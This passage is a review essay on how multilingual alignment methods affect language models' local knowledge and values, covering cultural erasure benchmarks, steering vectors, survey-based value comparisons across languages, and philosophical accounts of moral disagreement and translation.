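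Zhao and colleagues defend the shared target by saying that safety guidelines are universal, and cite the user policies of OpenAI and Meta. Those policies show what two American companies require of users everywhere, but they don't show that people everywhere agree. This difference hardly matters for most violent crime, but it would matter for advice about parents. Zhao and colleagues leave the values of different cultures to future work.

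MPO also seems to need examples in each language it is meant to improve. When Yang, Liu and colleagues (*LASA*, 2026) used it to train Qwen 2.5 in only English, Chinese and Korean, 46% of Swahili attacks still succeeded. Their own method reduced this to 13%. It detects harmful requests at a middle layer, where the model groups sentences more by meaning than by language.

### The share of water in the body and the emergency number

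Han and colleagues asked how such methods affect answers that ought to differ between languages. They distinguish universal questions, such as what percentage of the body is water, from local ones, such as what the emergency number is. A model should answer a universal question the same way in every language, but if it tells everyone that the emergency number is 911, many of them will get the wrong number.

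They measured universal knowledge with Global MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, and local knowledge with BLEnD, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries. BLEnD questions normally name a place, so the researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece", which left the language of the question as the only clue to the country. The six languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

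For each method, they calculated two changes from the original model:

- transfer = accuracy on universal questions after the method − accuracy before it
- localisation = accuracy on local questions after the method − accuracy before it

They plot each method on what they call the *transfer-localisation plane*, with transfer on the vertical axis and localisation on the horizontal. A method in the upper right improves both, while one in the upper left improves general knowledge but causes *cultural erasure*, the loss of a model's ability to give locally fitting answers. On average, all four methods landed in the upper left. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six languages.

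| Method | Universal questions | Transfer | Local questions | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9 | – | 47.6 | – |
| Translated instructions | 59.7 | +0.9 | 46.9 | −0.7 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2 | +2.3 | 45.0 | −2.7 |
| Preferences across languages | 60.8 | +1.9 | 44.3 | −3.4 |
| Steering towards English | 59.1 | +0.3 | 47.0 | −0.6 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between languages. After preference training, accuracy on local questions fell by 7.2 points in Arabic but by only 0.7 in Chinese. About 40% of the local questions had an American or British answer among the options, and the three methods that involve training made the model choose that answer more often. This supports the idea that the model replaced local answers with English ones.

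It is less certain how much of the loss comes from aligning the languages. Han and colleagues compared the trained models with a model that had received no post-training, but not with one trained on the English instructions alone, so some of the loss may be a side effect of training on any small set of instructions. Steering also lowered local accuracy, without any training. This suggests that the pull towards English causes some of the loss, though the drop was small.

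The test also has to match each language to a single place. It used Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic, although language is a weak sign of where someone lives. The correct emergency number for any question in Spanish would then be 112, but a caller in Mexico needs 911. Some answers that the test counts as erasure in Spanish or Arabic could therefore suit speakers in another country.

### Restoring the local answers

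A model that has stopped giving local answers may have lost the knowledge behind them or stopped using it. To find out which, Han and colleagues made a second vector. They took the activations for questions that name a place, subtracted those for the same questions without the place, and averaged the differences. Adding this local vector should push the model towards answers that fit a particular place.

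Around layer 20, the English vector and the local vector lie almost along the same line, so adding one interferes with the other. By layer 28, they are nearly at right angles, and the local vector can change local answers with little effect on universal ones. Han and colleagues therefore add the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28, a method they call surgical steering.

In the original model, this raised accuracy from 47.6% to 55.4% on local questions and from 58.9% to 59.4% on universal ones. The local vector accounted for nearly all of the improvement, giving 55.3% and 59.2% on its own. The gain on local questions was more than twice the largest loss in the table. Evidently, the model had much local knowledge that it did not normally use, even before anyone tried to make it behave alike in every language. But the vector came from other questions in the same benchmark,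 so the gain may be smaller for questions that users write themselves.

Steering did not remove the trade-off. After the same steering, the model trained on translated instructions scored 54.4% on local questions, and the one trained with preferences across languages scored 50.9%. The latter was 3.4 points behind the original model before steering and 4.5 points behind afterwards. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some local knowledge. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a stronger steering vector or a different layer might recover more. But even if the model still holds the knowledge, that doesn't help a user who gets the wrong emergency number.

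Another possible remedy is to draw the standard from all the languages instead of one. Resck and colleagues put the same everyday questions to three models in eight languages. For each question, they took the answer that the most languages agreed on and trained the model to prefer it in all eight. All three models became more consistent.

The researchers also checked for cultural erasure, using BLEnD questions that name the country. Qwen and Gemma lost at most 2.4 points. Llama lost 7.8 points on countries included in its training and 5.5 on others, although a softer version of the method recovered most of the loss. Because the questions named the country, failure to guess where the user lives can't explain Llama's loss. Resck and colleagues recommend training for consistency only if the model has been told whose culture applies, and warn that a developer could use the same technique to impose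 one culture's answers everywhere.

A model may also lose local answers without anyone aiming for uniformity. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million training examples as cultural or not. It labelled 65% of a sample of pre-training web text as cultural, but only 12% of a popular instruction dataset and less than 1% of a dataset for training models to reason. The labels are rough, since human checkers often disagreed with one another, and the datasets do not all come from one model's training. Even so, a developer who devotes more of post-training to mathematics and code trains the model on fewer answers that depend on place. The pattern is not inevitable, since 68% of an instruction dataset written by volunteers in many languages was labelled cultural.

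### From everyday facts to moral questions

A fact about daily life, such as an emergency number, is correct for everyone in a country, but people within every country disagree about moral questions, such as whether to obey a parent who objects to a new job. Researchers therefore have no agreed answers to moral questions against which to count a loss. But the methods work the same way on any subject. Middle-layer alignment brings together translations of a question about parents just as it does translations of a question about telephone numbers, so there is reason to expect a similar effect.

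No study seems to have used moral questions to repeat the comparison by Han and colleagues. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, argue that methods which push a model's reasoning in other languages towards its English reasoning fail for moral decisions, because cultures apply different moral frameworks. They base this claim on earlier work and did not test those methods against their own.

Lee and colleagues tested how moral training spreads between languages by training a small Qwen model in one language at a time to judge dilemmas from the viewpoint of a described character. Training in Hindi improved results in Korean by 2.1 points, and training in Korean also improved results in Hindi, which they attribute to similar word order. Chinese and Korean speakers share a Confucian heritage, yet training in Chinese added only 0.8 points in Korean, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese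 result by 0.4. These are small differences in one model. The character's stated values also determine the right answers, so the task measures how well a model applies given values, not which values it holds. If the pattern is general, though, moral training in one language will spread to others with similar grammar or script, whether or not their speakers share the same norms.

A developer can also make answers more uniform by having the model reason in English before it replies. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in one language or the other, in all four combinations. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Across the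 dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the question. Having models always reason in English would thus probably remove much of the difference between English and Chinese verdicts, though without any evidence that the English verdicts were better.

Training can erase differences in values even when it is meant to teach them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, then asked them to answer as people of various ages and classes from 14 countries. Every model matched real respondents more closely after training, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models had learned to give the most common answer for almost every person they were asked to represent, and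 their answers for different countries became much more alike. On a measure of how far answers differed between countries, real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it.

All the prompts were in English, so this was not a test of cross-lingual training. It does show that a model can match people's values better on average while losing the differences between those values. A version of Han and colleagues' test adapted to moral questions would have to measure both the average match and how well the differences are preserved.

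How much such a loss would matter depends on whether the differences were worth keeping. For local facts, Han and colleagues could check the model's answers against those of people who live in each country. For politics, *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether shifts in models' answers across 16 languages match survey data on the values of those languages' speakers. It found no significant match on any of 11 topics, though with so few languages it could have missed a real but modest one. If there is none, training a model to give the same political answers in every language would remove differences that did not reflect its users' views, but the developer would still have to choose those answers.

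## Whether a language tells a model whose values apply

If a model defers to parents more in Korean than in English, the difference can reflect Korean norms only if something connects the language to the people who hold those norms. The model could learn speakers' values from training text in their language, the user's language may indicate which community the user belongs to, or both.

Either connection can hold without the other. A model might learn the values of Spanish speakers perfectly from Spanish text and still give a user in Madrid an answer that suits Mexico City. A request in Icelandic almost certainly comes from an Icelander, but a model trained on very little Icelandic text may have learned hardly anything about what Icelanders think. A difference that nobody planned is defensible only if both connections hold, because the answer has to reflect the speakers' values and the user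 has to be one of those speakers.

### What a language shows about its user

Survey organisations question people in languages they understand, so their records show how poorly languages and countries match. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists the questionnaire languages for the World Values Survey and the related European Values Study. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve countries and territories, from Argentina to Puerto Rico, and only Arabic in seven, from Morocco to Iraq. Many countries also have several languages. In Ukraine, 54% of the questionnaires were in Ukrainian and 46% in Russian. In Nigeria, 55% were in English, 28% in Hausa and most of the rest in Yoruba.

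Researchers who compare models with surveys try to choose languages that avoid this problem. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) left out widely shared languages such as Spanish, because text from so many countries may contain very different values. It used languages largely tied to one country, including German and Hausa. Even these are imperfect, since Austrians and most Swiss respondents also answered the surveys in German.

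Migrants and bilingual people further weaken the link between language and community. Someone who grew up in Berlin with Turkish parents may ask a chatbot about a tax form in German and about a grandmother in Turkish. This person still belongs to the same community after switching languages halfway through a conversation. Language may still be a clue to the setting, since bilingual people often use one language with family and another at work. But in the joint testing exercise, Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers by the customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and no model could have worked out from the Cantonese that the users were in Canada.

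Even a good clue to the community may say little about the individual. Suppose that two communities are the same size, and that 60% of people in one and 40% in the other think a grown child should obey a parent about a job. (These numbers are invented.) If the language of a request identifies the user's community correctly 90% of the time, the chance that someone writing in the first community's language holds this view is

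0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

If the model didn't know the user's language, the chance that the user favours the obedient answer would be 50%. Knowing the language raises it by only 8 points, so a model that gave all these users the obedient answer would give 42% of them an answer they don't favour. Language is more informative on questions that divide communities sharply. In the World Values Survey, for example, national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable range from 1.1 to 9.0 on a ten-point scale.

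A user can also say where they live, which is better evidence of whose values apply than language is. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 uses this evidence. Pourdavood rewrote 55 survey questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying the user was writing from one of twelve countries. Pourdavood then used Claude Sonnet 4 itself to place each piece of advice on the survey's scale.

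Naming the country did not change the model's position in 75% of 545 comparisons. When the position did change, it moved towards the country's real views 60% of the time and away from them 40% of the time. The tone varied a little more than the substance. A named country is a much better clue to where the user lives than language is, yet it mostly did not change the advice. So if the model's advice does differ between languages, this is probably not because it infers where the user lives.

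### Whose values are in the text

Text could plausibly carry its speakers' values into a model, since a model that learns to predict deferential Korean pages may become more deferential in Korean. But the people who write a language's web pages are not a representative sample of its speakers, because they are more likely to be young, educated and living in cities. In a country such as Kenya, where 86% of survey questionnaires were in English, many of these writers use English rather than Swahili.

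Some of the text in a language comes from speakers of another. Developers often post-train models on machine-translated English, which expresses an English speaker's judgement in, say, Swahili words. Pre-training data may have a similar slant. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, cite earlier work that found a Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic. Those models had no English text to learn the bias from, so it probably came from the Arabic text.

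Governments write a good deal of the text in some languages. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of material from China's Publicity Department in open Chinese-language training data. A model they trained further on such material answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also answered such questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. An answer in Chinese may therefore reflect what the state publishes more than what Chinese speakers believe.

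The developer matters too. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked three chatbots the same questions in six languages. In one question, a user wanted to attend a protest against new labour laws, but the user's sister thought it was dangerous. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was encouraging in English but reliably tried to talk the user out of going in Chinese. ChatGPT readily gave advice on protesting when asked in Chinese. If Chinese text in general caused the reluctance, ChatGPT should have shown it as well, so the cause more likely lies in DeepSeek's own data or training.

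Later training in English can override any local values that pre-training text carries. Weeber and colleagues asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which help people compare their views with those of political parties. They kept the six of fifteen models whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed. The models' overall political leanings in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English, though there were exceptions on single issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did.

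Similar answers across languages could still be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues tried to change the models' opinions. They trained two small models to take left-wing or right-wing positions, using 20,000 examples built from party manifestos written in English. The answers shifted in the same direction in all five languages, with few differences between them, so these two models did not have a separate set of political opinions for each language. All five languages are Western and have plenty of training text, but the team expects that a language with little training data would also be unlikely to behave differently from English. However, they cite a study of twelve languages in which training models on text in other languages changed the models' cultural values without making them uniform.

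### Do answers differ, and do they move towards the speakers?

In most studies, *cultural alignment* means how closely a model's answers match a population's survey answers. To support the claim that text carries its speakers' values, a study would have to find that a model's answers differ between languages and that they shift towards what the speakers of each language believe.

Results on whether models answer differently in different languages vary with the questions asked. Piper's test was small, but human translators prepared the questions. It covered 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, with three models and three attempts per question. The answers were mostly very similar across languages. In every language, all three models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault.

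Where answers did differ, culture was often a poor explanation. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. That fits a familiar idea about Chinese families, but DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese. Piper concluded that people should be slow to attribute differences to culture when they may be random. Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before answering in the user's language, which could explain much of the similarity between languages. Li, Kang and De Bie's results support this explanation, because they found that the language of the reasoning affects verdicts more than the language of the question.

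*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026), a larger study, found more variation. It put survey questions to over thirty models in eight European languages, using only human translations and varying details such as the order of the answers. Every model that was trained to follow instructions and answered consistently seemed to answer some questions differently depending on the language, but on other questions all the models agreed in every language. If language affects only some topics, what a test finds depends on whether it includes them. This would explain why a test with 15 questions can find almost nothing while Anthropic's comparison of 20 languages finds differences in its own recent models.

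Vicario and colleagues tested whether such differences follow those between real populations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 13 questions that ask how far something can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The questions covered matters such as bribery, divorce, abortion and the death penalty. The researchers asked each question ten times in every available survey language and averaged the answers. For a country with several languages, they weighted each language by its share of the questionnaires, so the score for Ukraine is 54% the Ukrainian answer and 46% the Russian one. They then measured how far apart any two countries A and B are:

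d(A,B) = √[ (1/n) × Σ (a_i − b_i)² ]

Here a_i and b_i are the two countries' scores on question i, and n is the number of questions. The team calculated this distance once from the survey data and once from the model's answers. If the model's answers in each language reflected the values of that language's speakers, the two sets of distances would roughly agree.

The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but they showed a smaller gap between Western, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world than exists between their populations. Within each of these two groups, differences were about the same as in the populations or slightly larger. The gap shrank mainly on questions about abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers were similar in all languages. On political violence, which most populations reject, the model's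 answers varied more than the populations' do.

Part of this result follows from the method. The model gives Mexico and Argentina identical scores because both surveys were in Spanish, and it would do so whatever it had learned about the two countries. A shared language doesn't explain the compressed distance between Western and other countries, since they mostly use different languages, but that finding comes from only 13 questions and one small, older model.

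If models merely lacked skill in some languages, their answers should match speakers' values more closely as their language ability improves. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three from OpenAI. They asked each model to imagine how ten random people would reply to a question, rather than to give its own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and they compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey. The prompts never named a country, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant.

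The analysis estimated, roughly speaking, the following relationship:

match with survey = starting level of the model + 0.62 × consistency + slope × language ability

The slope between a model's ability in a language and its match with the opinions of that language's speakers can differ by model family and language. It was positive for Gemma in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was positive in English (0.11), close to zero in Danish (0.009) and negative in Dutch (−0.19). In Portuguese it was 0.089, which could be chance. Each family had only three models, so one unusual model could change a slope considerably. The safer conclusion is that better Dutch does not guarantee a better match with Dutch opinion.

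Danish and Dutch each have one main home country, so if text in those languages had determined the models' answers, the answers should have matched local opinion best. But five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Even the best matches reached a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. Almost any other population in the survey would be a better guide to Danish opinion than one of these models answering in Danish.

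The best evidence for the claim about text comes from *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models' answers usually matched a country's values better in that country's own language. Since the prompt already named the country, the language itself seems to have added something. But the effect was not consistent across models. American models matched China better in Chinese and the United States better in English, whereas Chinese models showed the reverse.

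The match was also poor in absolute terms. Sukiennik and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

ratio = distance of the country's real scores from the world average ÷ distance of the model's answers from the country's real scores

A model that gave the world average for every country would get a ratio of 1, because the two distances would be the same. Only five countries scored higher: the United States at 1.99, Germany at 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain barely above 1. For the other fifteen, the models would have come closer by ignoring the country and language and giving the world average. Countries with more web content in their language tended to have better ratios, as we would expect if the claim about text were right, but the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it may account for much of the pattern.

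### What readers take from a story

Surveys ask people to state their values outright, but few chatbot users do this. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, used stories instead. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into all 14 languages and asked three people per story and language to write down the story's moral, which gave 588 human morals. They then had seven models write morals for the same summaries, each time as a native speaker from the relevant country, and measured how similar the morals were in meaning.

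The story morals that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in different languages were much more alike than those people wrote. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the idea of justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper see this as a loss of cultural variety.

Their own human data make that doubtful. Morals written by two people who spoke different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. For two people who spoke the same language, the average was only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Almost all the variation was therefore between individuals rather than between languages, so we would expect one model answering in 14 languages to vary less than 14 different people, even if it captured every cultural difference. To show a specifically cultural loss, one would have to compare the similarity of the model's morals across languages with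 their similarity within a language, as the researchers did for people.

In a second survey, with over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred morals by people from their own region and language. They cared far more about whether the moral fitted the story, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. On this task, a reader's language is only a weak guide to their taste.

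### When the format matters more than the culture

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer to a survey question reveals something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five leading models of the time. They took 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than countries typically differed from their average (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

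Offering a neutral option had an even larger effect. An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose whose lives to save, and concluded that it valued people differently depending on their nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when the model had to choose between two countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

The way a researcher draws answers from a model matters as well. One can always take the model's most probable next word, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and one can ask for a bare number or let the model reason first. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried all four combinations on small models with 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The measure was the mean squared difference, which averages the squared gap between the model's answer m and the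 population's average h over all Q questions:

MSD = (1/Q) × Σ (m_q − h_q)²

The table compares one of them, a Mistral model, with the American public, and includes two pairs of human populations for reference. The last column converts each figure into a typical gap on a ten-point scale.

| Comparison | MSD | Typical gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| People in the US and the UK | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| People in Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 2.4 |
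| Mistral and the US, reasoning first, random draws | 0.022 | 1.3 |
| Mistral and the US, number only, random draws | 0.041 | 1.8 |
| Mistral and the US, number only, most probable words | 0.094 | 2.8 |
| Mistral and the US, reasoning first, most probable words | 0.188 | 3.9 |

The same model appears close to the United States in one row, but in another it appears further from the United States than Iran is from Germany. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could report either result in good faith, depending on which test they ran.

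A model's answers can also match a population's on average without being linked to one another as people's answers are. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far such links in the models' answers differ from those in human populations. Any two of the populations differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure. Mistral differed from the Americans by 1.62, even in the set-up that gave the closest average match.

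Comparing one model with national averages can also mislead, because averages hide the range of individual answers. Pourdavood found that on 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answers lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. It rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, for instance, when no country averages more than 9.02. But a country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10, and many people in tolerant countries do give that answer. Claude's position on such questions is therefore within the range of human opinion, though at its edge.

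These problems do not ruin every comparison between languages. Suppose a model's score in language L with format f is

y(L,f) = m + a(L) + b(f) + c(L,f) + noise

where m is the overall average, a is the effect of the language, b is the effect of the format, and c is any extra effect of that format in that language. For languages A and B with the same format, the difference is

y(A,f) − y(B,f) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A,f) − c(B,f)] + noise

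The general effect of the format, b, cancels out. If reversing the options raises every score by half a point in both Korean and English, the gap between them stays the same. But c can still create a false gap, for example if the model favours the first option in Korean but not in English. Khan and colleagues did not compare languages, so they show that b can be large but not how large c is. Their results weaken claims that a model "has" American values more than they weaken a careful comparison of its Korean and English answers.

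### People also change their answers with the language

Even if a careful test found that a model judges a dilemma differently in two languages, experiments with bilingual people give us reason to doubt that this would show the model has learned two sets of values.

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave 725 people two moral dilemmas in either their native language or a foreign one, chosen at random. Some participants were native Spanish speakers who had learned English, and others were native English speakers who had learned Spanish. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. When they read this dilemma in their native language, 18% said they would push the man, compared with 44% in their foreign language. In the other dilemma, pulling a switch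 saves the five by diverting the trolley towards one person, and about 80% said they would pull it in either language.

The participants answered differently because the language was foreign to them, not because reading Spanish gave them Spanish values. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people with different values chose different languages. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments on the cause. People using a foreign language gave less weight to rules such as the ban on killing, but no more weight to the number of lives saved. The researchers concluded that a foreign language blunts the emotional reaction to breaking a rule. A pooled analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021) found that the effect holds on average, although some experiments with very fluent bilinguals found none.

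Researchers have also put trolley problems to models in many languages. It would be rash to explain the models' answers in the same way as people's, since nobody has shown that models have emotions for a foreign language to blunt. But a person's moral answers can change with how well they know the language, even when their upbringing and beliefs are the same. Models are usually weaker in Swahili than in English, and this too could change their verdicts without any influence from Swahili norms.

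The effect also complicates using surveys as the standard. Many people in Nigeria and Kenya answered the World Values Survey in English, which for most of them is not a first language. If the effect extends from dilemmas to survey questions, their recorded views depend partly on the interview language.

### What a sound test needs

To test whether a model expresses the values of a language's speakers when it uses that language, researchers should first establish that speakers of two languages differ on a question, then check whether the model's answers differ in the same direction. They should also choose the questions and the method of analysis in advance. Khan and colleagues recommend registering these plans publicly, because with so many possible formats it is easy to find one that gives the expected result.

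The questions need human translation, as in the studies by Piper and by Labat and colleagues. Researchers should ask each question in the same set of formats in every language, so that they can compare the differences between languages with the differences that formats cause. Libovický advises letting the model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers per question and using more than one measure of similarity. Some of the questions should be requests for advice, since that is how most people encounter a model's values.

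To separate language from community, a test has to vary them independently. Researchers could ask a model the same question in Spanish with no country named, in Spanish as a user in Mexico, in Spanish as a user in Spain, and in English as a user in Mexico. If the answer changes with the language but not with the country, the model is reacting to the language itself. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, examine both factors in a similar way, with ten models and 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Researchers should also ask bilingual people the same questions in both of their languages, which would show how much of a shift to expect when the values stay the same.

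Finally, a model's answers in Danish should predict Danish opinion better than the world average does, and better than Swedish or German opinion does. The models in these studies mostly failed such comparisons, though nearly all of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Passing would show that a model can reproduce what Danes tell an interviewer, but not whether Danes want a chatbot to repeat those views when they ask it for advice, which the survey didn't cover.

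## Telling moral disagreement from mistranslation

Comparing moral answers in two languages requires that both groups answered the same question. If the translation changed the question, a gap between the answers is not evidence about values, even if the samples are perfectly representative.

### Three reasons for a different answer

A translated moral question can get a different answer for three reasons. A *mistranslation* changes the question. With a *difference in assumed facts*, the question is the same, but people fill in its missing details differently. With a *difference in values*, people answer the same question and assume the same facts, but still disagree.

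Suppose researchers ask in an English survey whether a grown child should "listen to" a parent who objects to the child's new job, and many English speakers take this to mean hearing the parent out. The literal Korean equivalent often means doing as one is told, so Korean speakers may answer a question about obedience instead. It would be better to ask in both languages whether the child should do as the parent wishes.

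People may still picture different families. Korean respondents might imagine a child whose parents will depend on that income in old age, while English speakers might imagine one whose parents have good pensions. Both groups could hold the same principle, that those who will bear the cost of a decision should have a say in it. The researcher can test this by stating that the parents don't need the money. If the answers still differ, a difference in values becomes the most likely explanation. The percentages below are invented.

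| Version of the question | Yes in Korean | Yes in English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the child "listen to" the parent? | 60 | 85 | −25 |
| Should the child do as the parent wishes? | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| The same, and the parents don't need the money | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The mistranslation makes English speakers look more dutiful when they are actually less dutiful. Correcting it reverses the gap, and stating the facts in the question then shrinks the gap to 15 points. Even that may not be wholly due to values, since no question can state every fact that matters.

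Philosophers use the same distinctions to ask how much moral disagreement is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each judgement concerns only the society that makes it, and living conditions differ, both societies may be applying the same basic principles. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects. But in 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes, and thought no difference in factual beliefs could explain this. Other philosophers have disputed this conclusion.

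### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a phrase book that translates one of their words as "good". The missionary calls people good if they are meek and gentle, whereas the cannibals apply their word to people who are bold and collect many scalps.

Hare concluded that the phrase book is right, because both words serve to commend. If "good" only described people, the missionary would be talking about gentleness and the cannibals about boldness, and they would have nothing to disagree about. But they do disagree, about what kind of person to admire. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli, 2020) summarises the argument. Real disagreement requires shared meaning, and groups with very different standards for "good" can really disagree, so what they share must be the element of endorsement.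 Hare called the standards *criteria* and kept them apart from meaning. Sharpness, for example, is a criterion for a good knife but not what "good" means (Moral Apologetics, *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*).

Philippa Foot replied that people cannot choose any criteria they like for a moral word, because moral words must have some connection with what helps or harms people. If the cannibals applied their word only to people who clasped their hands three times an hour, we would have little reason to translate it as "good" in a moral sense, however warmly they said it. Their actual word does have such a connection, since boldness could well help a tribe to survive.

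Hare holds that two speakers disagree when they commend things that cannot both be chosen, even if their standards have little in common. Foot replies that we must also be able to recognise the standards as moral ones. A translator of "good" should therefore look for the word people use to praise, which may not be the word they apply to the people we call good.

### Moral Twin Earth

Four decades later, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar idea against *naturalism*, the theory that moral properties are natural properties. In one version, "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain another liquid, XYZ, that people there call "water". Their word refers to XYZ, so they don't contradict us if they say "Water is not H₂O".

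Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the use of "right" depends on how much happiness an act produces, as in the summary in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), and that on the other planet it depends on whether the act respects certain duties. The argument then runs:

1. If the naturalist theory is true, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
2. An Earthling who calls an act right and a Twin Earthling who calls it wrong are then not contradicting each other.
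3. But they seem to be really disagreeing.
4. The theory is therefore false.

*Moral Kombat* illustrates the second step with two speakers from different worlds. Sonya says policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano says they are not. On the naturalist theory, both statements could be true.

Merli points out that the argument needs the two planets to keep different moral theories even after all possible reflection. People who had reflected that far would already have considered the other planet's theory and rejected it. Merli thinks they would also deny that the other planet means the same by "right", and that we should trust their judgement over our first impression. In *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, Muñoz builds on Janice Dowell's objection that competent speakers of English have no special insight into what words mean in an invented language, so their intuitions about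 Twin Earth are poor evidence. The same doubt applies to intuitions about Hare's cannibals. Horgan and Timmons defend such intuitions against another critic in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

One can also deny that disagreement requires shared meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers see moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, in which people want things that cannot all happen. On this view, Sonya and Kano disagree if she wants to repeal a policy and he wants to keep it, even if their moral words refer to different things.

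This suggests testing for moral disagreement by dropping the disputed word and checking whether a conflict remains. If Korean and English speakers know all the facts about the new job and still advise the child differently, they disagree morally. If they give the same advice and differ only over whether to call it "obeying", they mean different things by the word.

### Davidson's principle of charity

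Hare tells us that the cannibals use their word to praise, but a real translator would have to find this out. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. An interpreter can observe which sentences people accept and when, but whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. If a speaker points at an overcast sky and accepts a sentence we have translated as "the sky is clear", either the speaker is mistaken or our translation is wrong.

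Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume that speakers are right about most things and choose the translation that fits this assumption. Disagreement then makes sense only between people who agree about much else. If people apply a word translated as "wrong" to kindness and never to murder, the interpreter should conclude that it doesn't mean "wrong". But if they apply it to murder, theft and betrayal, and also to taking a job against a parent's wishes, the translation is probably correct and the last case is a real disagreement.

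The main objection to charity is that an interpreter who always chooses the more agreeable translation will find agreement even where there is none. Richard Grandy therefore proposed a "principle of humanity", under which the interpreter tries to make speakers understandable rather than correct. The interpreter can then accept that speakers sincerely hold a view he or she rejects, if their upbringing and experience explain it. Charity about beliefs in general also leaves room for moral differences, because agreement about weather, food and tools may be enough to translate most of a language.

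One bizarre survey answer among many familiar ones is a reason to check the translation first. A consistent difference across many differently worded questions is better evidence of a difference in values.

### Filial piety and other thick concepts

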